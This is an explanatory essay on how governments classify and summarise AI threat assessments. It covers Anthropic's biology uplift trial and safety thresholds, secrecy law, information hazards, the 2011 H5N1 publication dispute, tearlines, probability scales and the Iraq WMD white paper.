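# Classified findings and public summaries in government AI threat assessments

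## What government AI threat assessments are and why developers want them

A threat assessment is a government's judgement of who could cause a particular harm, by what means, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Intelligence services and security ministries have long written them about terrorism, espionage and foreign weapons programmes, and now write them about artificial intelligence too, often to judge whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The UK government published an assessment of generative AI in 2023, and the US Department of Homeland Security published one on AI and CBRN threats in 2024. The full findings often stay secret, and outsiders then get a public summary, meaning any version a government releases with material left out, such as a fact sheet or a redacted report.

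Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have reason to want more than that. Before each release they have to decide how far to restrict what the model will do, and the right choice depends partly on facts about attackers that software companies are poorly placed to collect.

Developers can run capability evaluations themselves, testing whether a model can do something that would matter in an attack. These evaluations differ from threat assessments because they cannot measure an attacker's intent. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines a threat as a malicious risk involving an actor with intent. A tester can establish that a model answers virology questions better than virologists do without knowing whether any group wants a pathogen, has a laboratory or would think of consulting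 a chatbot.

Developers already rely on government judgements that they can read. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The explanation rests partly on Anthropic's own tests, which showed that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with a stated baseline, such as internet search alone. The explanation also rests on the US Intelligence Community's public threat assessment for 2026, which judged that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes, something Anthropic could not have learned by testing Fable 5.

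### From threat model to decision

A risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 shows how a developer moves from concern about biological weapons to a product decision. It starts with a threat model, which describes an actor, a route to harm and the step at which an AI model could help. In this case, an individual or small group with limited resources produces a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic gives priority to pathogens with pandemic potential. It ranks chemical weapons lower because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and each would give the authorities a chance to notice. Anthropic excludes radiological and nuclear weapons because it thinks access to materials limits those attackers more than knowledge does, although it says it is working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risk.

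Each of these rankings rests on a belief about what holds attackers back. Anthropic based its beliefs on consultations with experts, including staff from Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and on a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Governments may have better evidence, because police and intelligence services hold records of plots that failed or that they broke up before the public heard of them. These records can show whether the plotters ran out of money, could not buy equipment or could not get an organism to grow.

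Anthropic fears that a model could raise a novice to the level of an expert. It assumes that making a biological weapon takes months and that a non-expert would have to return to the model dozens of times along the way. The company therefore worries most about jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that work across the whole subject and leave the model's abilities intact, and less about those that work briefly. Anthropic concedes that its assumption may be wrong, because someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out with no further help. Case files on how past weapon-makers learned to make their weapons would be direct evidence on this question.

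To measure uplift, Anthropic ran a controlled trial. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, and the other participants had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

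Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 times the control score, or about 70% in this trial. A threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or a government has said it will act. Opus 4 scored below it, but Anthropic gives the score a margin of 13 points either way. The resulting range of 50% to 76%, or twice to about three times the control score, includes the threshold, so the trial could not establish whether the model had reached it. Other evidence was mixed. All the participants made critical failures in their plans. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would stop many real attackers.

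Anthropic applied its stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), anyway. They include automated filters that block dangerous answers in real time and tighter controls against theft of the model. Anthropic has described the step as precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific or technical education develop such weapons. Sonnet 4 stayed under the lighter protections. The company has since given ASL-3 protection to every model of similar or greater general capability without repeating the trial each time, so its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 uses trial results from an older model.

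*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several other developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

### Why testing leaves the question open

A score on a written plan is a long way from a probability of attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes to bridge the distance by breaking a scenario into measurable steps, from the model's capability to the final harm, and attaching a number to each. Some invented figures show what this involves. Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, that one in five arrives at a workable plan, that one in a hundred of those produces the agent, and that half of those release it effectively. The expected number of attacks is

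10 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 a year,

or one a century. If an AI model raised the share of groups with a workable plan from one in five to one in two, the result would be 0.025 a year, or one attack every forty years.

A developer can run experiments on planning, but it has almost no way to find out how many groups try. If the true number were one instead of ten, both results would fall tenfold. The chance of producing the agent is nearly as hard for it to estimate. Anthropic says its scores are hard to translate into real-world danger partly because it does not know how skilled attackers are, and because experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and not from text. It also has to test models on proxies, tasks that call on similar skills without being dangerous themselves. Bengio and colleagues make a related point about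 uplift studies, where the law limits what researchers may test and governments often classify the relevant data.

The wording of a threshold can make it depend even more on outside knowledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's safety framework, which uses a threshold based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Judging that requires knowing what else the attacker could turn to, including suppliers, state sponsors and trained recruits.

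These gaps matter more now that models have improved. Since August 2026, according to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic has acted as though its models can significantly assist people seeking chemical or biological weapons. A model would reach the company's higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* objects that most of the case for this conclusion depends on the judgements of what may be fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Few people have worked on real weapons programmes, and most of them did so for a government.

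Developers do have one kind of evidence about attackers, which is what people type into their products. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biology. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), which draws on press coverage, reports that in some of the biological cases Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Developers and governments each have information the other needs. In 2023, the UK assessors conceded that they would probably lack full insight into what private companies were building.

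### Classification, clearance and need to know

Exchange is difficult because much of what governments know about attackers is classified, and the law restricts classified information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to whether disclosure could be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The UK's levels are Official, which covers routine government business, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is a government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with material up to a given level, but the holder must also need each document for their work. Anthropic points out that millions of people hold US Secret or Top Secret clearances, and it supplies a version of Claude to cleared users on isolated government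 networks. The same clearance would not by itself entitle an Anthropic engineer to read a given threat assessment. A US document can generally be declassified only by the official who classified it, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone the agency has authorized. An agency normally needs another agency's consent to release that agency's secrets, so an assessment that draws on several agencies may need the consent of all of them before a developer outside the system can see it.

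### The bodies involved

In the United States, the relevant knowledge and authority are divided among several agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) deals with terrorism and other attacks on US territory, and wrote the 2024 report on AI and CBRN threats. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under an executive order of June 2026, it also determines which AI models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the country's nuclear warheads and employs people who know how such weapons work.

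Developers deal most directly with CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, which has changed its name twice. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) read as a sign of the new priority on innovation. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order has left some of them unsure what to write. By early November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

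The centre's work has changed less than its name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre test their models before release, and that it had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations and works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and testing. It is small for the job, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press story that gives these figures, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing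 its research.

That counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests leading models before and after release and passes its findings to the companies and to national security officials. According to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and with defence science agencies. A separate profession of intelligence assessors, some of them in the Joint Intelligence Organisation at the Cabinet Office, uses both secret and open material to assess hostile states and groups for ministers. These assessors express likelihood on a fixed scale, on which "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. The 2023 UK paper uses the same scale and draws partly on intelligence assessments, though it names no body as its author.

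Both testing institutes can therefore discuss with a company how its model performed. But judgements about who might misuse the model, and what would stop them, often come from colleagues who cannot share their evidence. A developer may learn that officials consider a certain kind of attack unlikely, or a certain capability alarming, without learning why. It then has to decide how to act on a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

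## Why governments withhold findings: dangerous information, secret sources and legal limits

Officials may withhold a finding because its content would help an attacker, because releasing it would expose how they learned it, or because a law or treaty prevents its release. They may also withhold it to protect a company's secrets or because secrecy benefits the people in charge. A developer who knows the reason can judge what else to ask for, because each reason applies to different parts of an assessment.

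### Dangerous information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards*, defining it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, or in proof that something can be done (Bostrom's example is a nuclear bomb), from which a capable reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially effective option, even one already in print. Attackers have many options to search through, and defenders shorten that search when they publish the threats they fear most.

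All of these can occur in a single AI threat assessment. Suppose assessors find that a model can solve a problem that earlier plotters could not. The solution is a data hazard, the fact that it exists is an idea hazard, and a ranking that puts this route to a weapon above others is an attention hazard. If the government deleted only the solution from the published version, readers would still learn that one exists and which route to look into.

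Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea may infer that it is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom's definition, read literally, covers almost every reason for secrecy, including trade secrets and embarrassing facts, for which he has separate names. In debates about AI and weapons, people usually have the narrower worry that the content of a finding would help someone carry out an attack.

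### Secret sources

Sources and methods are the people, intercepts and techniques through which a government obtains intelligence. A finding can endanger them even if it is useless to an attacker. Suppose an informant reports that an extremist group has given up trying to make a toxin. Nobody could build a weapon with that news, but if only four people knew of the decision, the group would learn from its publication that one of the four had talked.

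In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) quoted a former official as saying that careless declassification could expose cyber exploits (ways of breaking into computers), damage relations with other countries and get people killed. Exploits are among the methods that secrecy protects, because an exploit stops working once the target learns of it and repairs the flaw.

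Open research can let an agency publish a finding it would otherwise withhold to protect an informant. If a university reaches the same conclusion from its own experiments, the agency can cite the university instead. But a recipe for a pathogen is equally dangerous whatever its source, so open research does not make it safer to publish.

### Law and treaty

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets out the general US rules. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it and it falls into one of eight categories, including intelligence sources and methods, information from foreign governments, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify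 information, the official must not classify it. Officials normally set a date for release, no more than 25 years ahead. The order makes exceptions for information that would reveal a human source and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

Nuclear weapons information is governed by the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls the act the most notable exception to a classification system that presidents otherwise run by executive order. The act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, without any official's decision, until the government removes it from the category.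 The government has argued that this applies even to work by private individuals who have never seen a classified document, and the courts have not settled the point. If the government is right, an AI company could accidentally create classified documents by questioning its own model about bomb design.

The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions limit what researchers can safely test, although they don't classify anything. They ban states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons and from helping anyone else to do so, and member states have turned these bans into domestic law. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study how far AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or the conventions. This legal risk is greatest in real-world uplift studies, so researchers often use benign proxy tasks instead, such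 as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Information hazards also discourage publication, and secrecy is especially common for data on how states use AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, evaluators report their biological and chemical results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them entirely.

If a government tells developers nothing about a question, they should therefore not assume that it has a secret answer, because the experiment needed to settle the question may be illegal for anyone to run.

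### Company secrets and official convenience

Government testers may learn things that a developer's competitors would like to know, such as how a model or its safeguards work. Bostrom calls the risk that a rival firm will obtain such knowledge an intellectual property hazard. This would harm the company but may pose no danger to the public. The Obama administration's order does not allow officials to classify information to restrain competition, and it usually does not cover a company's own secrets unless the government comes to control them. Officials protect these secrets instead through contracts and through the trade secrets exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records.

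Withholding findings for convenience serves officials rather than the public. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment, but they can withhold a document without classifying it. US agencies must also protect some material known as "controlled unclassified information". CBS News reported in *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* on a 2026 proposal that would let the defence secretary withhold such material from people who request it under public-access laws.

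Some secrecy that looks self-serving can be defended because it protects frank debate. Bostrom cites a study of the US interest-rate committee that found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve began to publish detailed transcripts. Analysts might become just as cautious if they expected every draft to be published. That is a reason to keep drafts and internal arguments private, but not the final judgement.

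### Classified information and hazardous information

Classification is a legal status, while hazard depends on what a reader could do with the information. The four combinations all occur.

| | Would help an attacker | Would not help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Classified** | Key design concepts of a nuclear weapon | An informant's report that a group has abandoned its plans |
| **Not classified** | The full methods in two 2011 papers on transmissible bird flu | The US Intelligence Community's public judgement that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes |

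Under Executive Order 13526, unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information. WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Anyone could then download them, but officials still had to treat them as classified.

Compiling public facts can create a hazard, a classified document or both. Suppose one public record gives the model of control system that a water company uses, another describes a flaw in that model, and a third shows that the company has postponed its repairs. An attacker who reads all three can identify the company as a target. The order lets officials classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that no single item reveals and if that connection meets the usual standards for classification. The compilation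 can be hazardous even if they don't classify it, and they generally have no power over one that a private person makes.

Restricted Data is the contested exception. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written the article largely from unclassified material and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

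Analysts compile most of a threat assessment from scientific papers, past plots and test results, and then judge which route to an attack deserves the most concern. An agency may therefore have good grounds to classify an assessment even if every fact in it has been published, and a developer who collects the same papers may not reach the same ranking.

### The dispute over two bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu does not pass easily between people, but by May 2012 it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded research into whether the virus could change to spread between people. Groups led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam each produced a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for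 people. In 2011 Kawaoka sent his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Fouchier sent his to the American journal *Science*. According to Gottron and Shea (2012), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, NIH did not realise that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers.

The government asked its expert advisory panel on such research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to review both papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes five and a half weeks of deliberation, with hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. In November 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never recommended such a restriction before. One member, Arturo Casadevall,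 disliked redaction in principle but decided the work was too easy to copy.

Officials did not classify the papers. A 1985 presidential directive says that fundamental research should remain unrestricted and that classification is the proper tool in the rare cases that call for restriction. Classification was poorly suited to these papers because both reported basic science and one came from a Dutch laboratory. The government could only make a request, which the journals were free to refuse.

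The board wanted scientists and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the full methods, but there was no system for distributing them. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that both journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the government created one. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* adds that a University of Maryland group under John Steinbruner had seen the need for such a system about five years earlier and told the board, to no effect. Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, said that working out how to distribute the material was "not our job".

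A system for selective access proved too hard to build under pressure. It required someone to store the data, vet present and future researchers, and decide how to punish anyone who passed the details on. Gottron and Shea explain that fundamental research is exempt from US export controls but loses the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A scientist may then need a licence to discuss the results with a foreign student, even in an American laboratory. The NIH director, Francis Collins, told the board that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly.

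Redaction also threatened a 2011 international agreement that links the supply of flu virus samples to a share in the benefits of the research. Countries that had suffered from H5N1 might see redaction as a breach and stop sending samples. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 backed full publication. The 22 experts there included Kawaoka and Fouchier, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

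In March 2012 the board met again to consider revised papers. Because selective access was out of reach, it had to choose between publishing the methods in full and not publishing at all. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after further revision. The majority believed that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help health officials monitor the virus, and that international cooperation would suffer if the United States suppressed them. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper gave attackers immediate and direct help. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

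The board still called a secure way to share sensitive science a critical need, and Keim and several colleagues said they would have preferred controlled access. It is therefore hard to tell whether the members mainly changed their minds about the danger or mainly ran out of alternatives. Gottron and Shea observe that the board never stated how much weight it gave each factor. The board had also heard a classified briefing before it voted, so outsiders could not fully check its decision, even though it favoured openness.

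Michael Osterholm, a board member who dissented, complained that the presentations had favoured publication. Another member, Michael Imperiale, admitted that he had thought about the risk of offending NIH, which ran the board and funded many of its members' research, but said he voted according to his conscience.

### The case for withholding and the problem of over-classification

The argument for withholding a dangerous finding starts with two points that are hard to dispute. Hostile people who learned of the finding could mount an attack more easily or do more damage, and publication would reach them along with everyone else. Nobody can recall a finding once it is out or, as Osterholm put it, "You can't unring a bell."

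The argument also requires that attackers could use the finding and could not easily get it elsewhere. NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) gives a partial test, in which restriction is easier to justify when the possible harm is substantial and near, countermeasures are weak, and misuse would take little extra information and only skills and materials that are easy to get. Withholding a finding from the public protects less if it would help only people who already have a state laboratory.

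The expected harm from publishing a finding must also exceed what defenders lose if it is withheld. Suppose, with invented figures, that publication raises the chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 100,000. The expected harm is 100 deaths. If the added chance is one in a million, it is ten deaths. If publication would also save 50 lives through better vaccines, the finding should stay secret under the higher estimate and be published under the lower one. Gottron and Shea say that there is no accepted method for determining such probabilities precisely, so equally competent experts can reach opposite conclusions.

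Nobody can calculate the answer, so the argument depends on the judgement and motives of the officials who decide. Critics object that officials habitually over-classify, making information secret when it need not be or giving it a higher level of secrecy than it needs.

Official reviews support the complaint. The bipartisan Moynihan Commission, set up to study government secrecy, reported in 1997 that a culture of secrecy was deeply entrenched in the executive branch. It urged Congress to pass a law allowing agencies to classify information only where they could demonstrate a need. Congress largely ignored the proposal, although it passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for greater openness, cites figures from the Information Security Oversight Office, which monitors classification. In 2017 agencies reported 58,501 original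 decisions, in which an official classified something new, and 49 million derivative decisions, in which someone copied, extracted or summarised existing secrets. That is about 840 derivative decisions for every original one. The office has published no totals since, because agencies' data were too poor to use. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that defence officials are still looking for easier ways to manage a growing volume of secret material.

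These counts do not measure how many decisions were wrong, and a single justified secret can generate thousands of derivative decisions as people forward and summarise it. Secrecy spreads because anyone who summarises a classified source must carry its markings into the new document, and a writer in a hurry may find it easier to mark a whole assessment secret than to separate the safe paragraphs. To prevent this, the order directs agencies to mark each portion separately and, where practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in an addendum. Agencies also disagree with one another. The Knight First Amendment Institute says that the CIA has overruled State Department decisions to declassify documents, and similar inconsistency led the DHS to call in 2024 for common classification guidance on AI and CBRN threats.

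Over-classification is a good reason to distrust vague appeals to national security. It casts much less doubt on the need to keep a bomb design or an informant's name secret, because the harm from releasing either is easy to describe.

### Details or conclusions

Most information hazards require withholding only the details. Under the NSABB's original plan, readers would have learned that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals but not how to make it so. Governments must also withhold the conclusion when it would itself help an attacker, as when assessors identify an overlooked method as the easiest route to mass casualties.

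The risk that releasing a finding will expose sources and methods depends largely on how many ways the government could have learned it. A broad judgement about extremists' interest in AI could rest on dozens of sources, so an agency can release it in a tearline, a part of an intelligence report written for people with a lower clearance or none. But if only one person could have revealed a particular group's decision, the conclusion alone may identify that person, even though the technical details of the group's failed experiment might be harmless.

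Restricted Data mostly concerns details. A government can say that a model gives no meaningful help with nuclear weapons without revealing a design, though the questions and answers behind that statement might reveal one. Intelligence from a foreign government may have to stay entirely secret if that government objects to its release. The weapons conventions restrict experiments and assistance, but they give a government no general reason to hide its conclusion about a risk. A company's trade secrets justify removing technical details, but not withholding the fact that its model failed a safety test.

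Agencies may also withhold findings to avoid embarrassment, for example when they missed a threat or their findings contradict government policy. The conclusions are usually more embarrassing than the supporting data. If an agency gives no reason for withholding a finding, outsiders cannot tell whether it is avoiding embarrassment or protecting a source. US rules already require the classifying official to record which legal category applies, unless that record would itself reveal a secret, so an agency could often tell a developer the category without disclosing the finding.

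## What a public summary keeps and what it loses

After officials decide what to withhold, they have to turn the rest into something outsiders can read. They have four main ways to do this, and some make it clearer than others that material is missing.

A fact sheet is a new document, usually a page or two long, in which officials present the conclusions they most want the public to know. Readers cannot see what the writers cut, or where.

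A redacted report is the original with some passages blacked out. Readers can see the gaps and sometimes the legal grounds for them. In 2024 the US government released a 2019 paper by the National Intelligence University, a government college for intelligence staff, with a code beside each deletion, such as (b)(6) for personal privacy. Without an explanation, readers may misjudge a gap. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee published a report on Iraq with large sections blacked out. The National Security Archive (2004), which collects declassified records, explained that the CIA was still reviewing those sections because the committee had kept them from the agency until publication, so that nobody could leak or spin the committee's findings first.

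A declassified paper is formerly secret text that an official has cleared for release. If the agency clears only the main conclusions, readers get the analysts' own words but little of the support for those conclusions.

Tearlines get their name from paper reports, whose recipients could tear off the part they were free to pass on. The current US rules are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The directive requires the facts and judgements in a tearline to be consistent with the original report. Writers may leave out some material, such as information that a foreign government supplied under restrictions and details that would identify a source. Many tearlines never become public, because they are still classified, only at a lower level than the original.

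Agencies must attach tearlines to threat reports marked "Originator Controlled", which others may not pass on without the originating agency's consent. The rule exempts National Intelligence Estimates and other finished assessments that draw on all sources, so an agency's overall judgement of the risk from AI would probably be exempt. Recipients can still request a tearline for an exempt report. The agency should normally answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and must justify a refusal. But ODNI wrote this procedure for intelligence agencies, so a developer would probably need one of them to ask on its behalf.

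### Six layers of depth

Two summaries of the same length can differ greatly in depth, meaning how much of an assessment a reader can check and use. A full assessment has six layers:

- The conclusion is what the analysts think is happening or will happen.
- Likelihood and confidence are how probable they think it is, and how firm a basis they have for that estimate.
- The evidence is what they know from informants, intercepts, experiments and published work.
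- The reasoning connects the evidence to the conclusion, and includes any assumptions that fill gaps.
- Scenario detail describes who would do what, with what equipment and in what order.
- The threshold is the point at which the government will act.

US analysts must include most of these layers in the original assessment. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), they must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and tell readers if a judgement has changed. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* adds that source descriptions should help readers judge the quality and scope of the evidence. The analytic standards do not require a threshold, which policy officials usually set.

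### An invented assessment and its tearline

Suppose a government assesses whether criminals will use AI models to forge rail tickets. The table shows the government's secret findings next to a tearline for rail companies and AI developers.

| Layer | Secret assessment | Tearline |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | A named gang will forge tickets on a large scale within a year, using AI models | Criminals will do so |
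| Likelihood and confidence | Likely; moderate confidence | Likely; moderate confidence |
| Evidence | An informant saw the gang buy ticket paper. In an intercepted message, a member complains that its barcodes fail at station gates. In a government laboratory, barcodes made with a model opened 12 gates out of 40 | "Several sources and technical tests" |
| Reasoning | The gang has paper and customers and lacks only working barcodes. Analysts assume that no railway employee will supply them | None |
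| Scenario detail | The gang will sell return tickets for one holiday weekend, when staff are busiest | The forgeries will involve barcodes |
| Threshold | The transport ministry will replace the barcodes once a model can open 20 gates out of 40 | None |

A rail company learns enough from the tearline to start checking barcodes more carefully, but a developer whose new model can open 18 gates learns much less. The developer cannot tell that its model exceeds the government's result by 50%, or that the model is two gates short of the threshold. It also doesn't know that the gang already has everything else it needs, which is the main reason to worry about the model.

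The writer could have put the laboratory result into the tearline unchanged, because it exposes no informant. The reasoning is harder to release. The agency knows about the failed barcodes only from an intercepted message, so publishing that detail might alert the gang that someone is reading its messages.

### What a stated probability tells a reader

The word "likely" in the tearline is useful only to readers who know what the analysts mean by it. The British scale, the probability yardstick, appears below as the UK government printed it in 2023, beside a similar ODNI scale with different boundaries.

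| UK term | UK range | Nearest US term | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

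In the 2023 paper, the assessors judged that generative AI was "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between about one in four and one in three, though someone reading quickly might take it as a dismissal. An American analyst could use the same word for a chance of 45%.

The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says analysts express uncertainty in words rather than numbers because most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The guidance also warns analysts against words such as "might", which hint at a judgement without making clear what it is.

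A reader who cannot see the evidence can still use a probability. A developer can put it into a risk calculation, and outsiders can check over many judgements whether events that analysts call highly likely happen 80% to 90% of the time. A single judgement is much harder to check, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

A developer that knows only the probability can't tell how far to revise it when it gets new evidence of its own. Suppose two agencies each say a forged barcode has a 30% chance of opening a gate, but one has tested 1,000 barcodes and the other has tested ten. A developer then tests ten more of the same kind, and eight work. If it pools the results, the first agency's estimate rises only to 30.5% (308 out of 1,010), while the second's rises to 55% (11 out of 20).

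Confidence ratings are meant to convey this difference. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low based on the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. But a developer can't tell from a rating whether the government has already used the developer's own published tests. If it has, the developer will count the same evidence twice when it combines its results with the government's estimate.

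Ratings are also less consistent than they look. The National Intelligence University found that US agencies defined confidence differently and seemed to default to "moderate" in most products. Analysts also can't choose confidence and likelihood independently. In the university's example, an analyst could say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but it would make no sense to call the invasion almost certain and have low confidence in that judgement. ODNI now forbids analysts to combine the two scales in one sentence because senior officials found it so confusing.

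### The Iraq estimate and the white paper

The best-documented comparison of a secret assessment with its public version comes from the months before the Iraq war. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They also published an unclassified white paper on the subject, which the Bush administration cited in its case for war.

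An analyst had begun the white paper in May, months before senators asked for the estimate. The official in charge later thought the draft's summary was weak, so his staff replaced it with a declassified version of the estimate's key judgements (its main conclusions). The public and classified versions had almost the same layout, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) identified important differences in wording.

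In the estimate, analysts wrote "we judge" before the claim that Iraq had some lethal biological agents, and "we assess" before the claim that it had resumed making chemical ones. The white paper stated both claims as facts. The analysts put Iraq's chemical stockpile at probably 100 metric tons or more, and possibly as much as 500, but admitted that they had "little specific information" about it. The white paper stated that Iraq probably had "a few hundred metric tons" and left out the admission.

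The drafters also obscured disagreements. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought it wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Department of Energy, whose staff included the government's nuclear experts, thought it probably did not. The agencies that analyse intelligence from all sources were evenly split, but the public read that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" disagreed. The drafters also left out a footnote to the estimate in which Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones, disputed that Iraq was building its new drone mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons.

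The white paper also added a phrase about potential use against the US homeland to the estimate's list of ways Iraq could deliver biological agents. The committee found that this addition conveyed a level of threat inconsistent with the estimate, and concluded that removing caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public.

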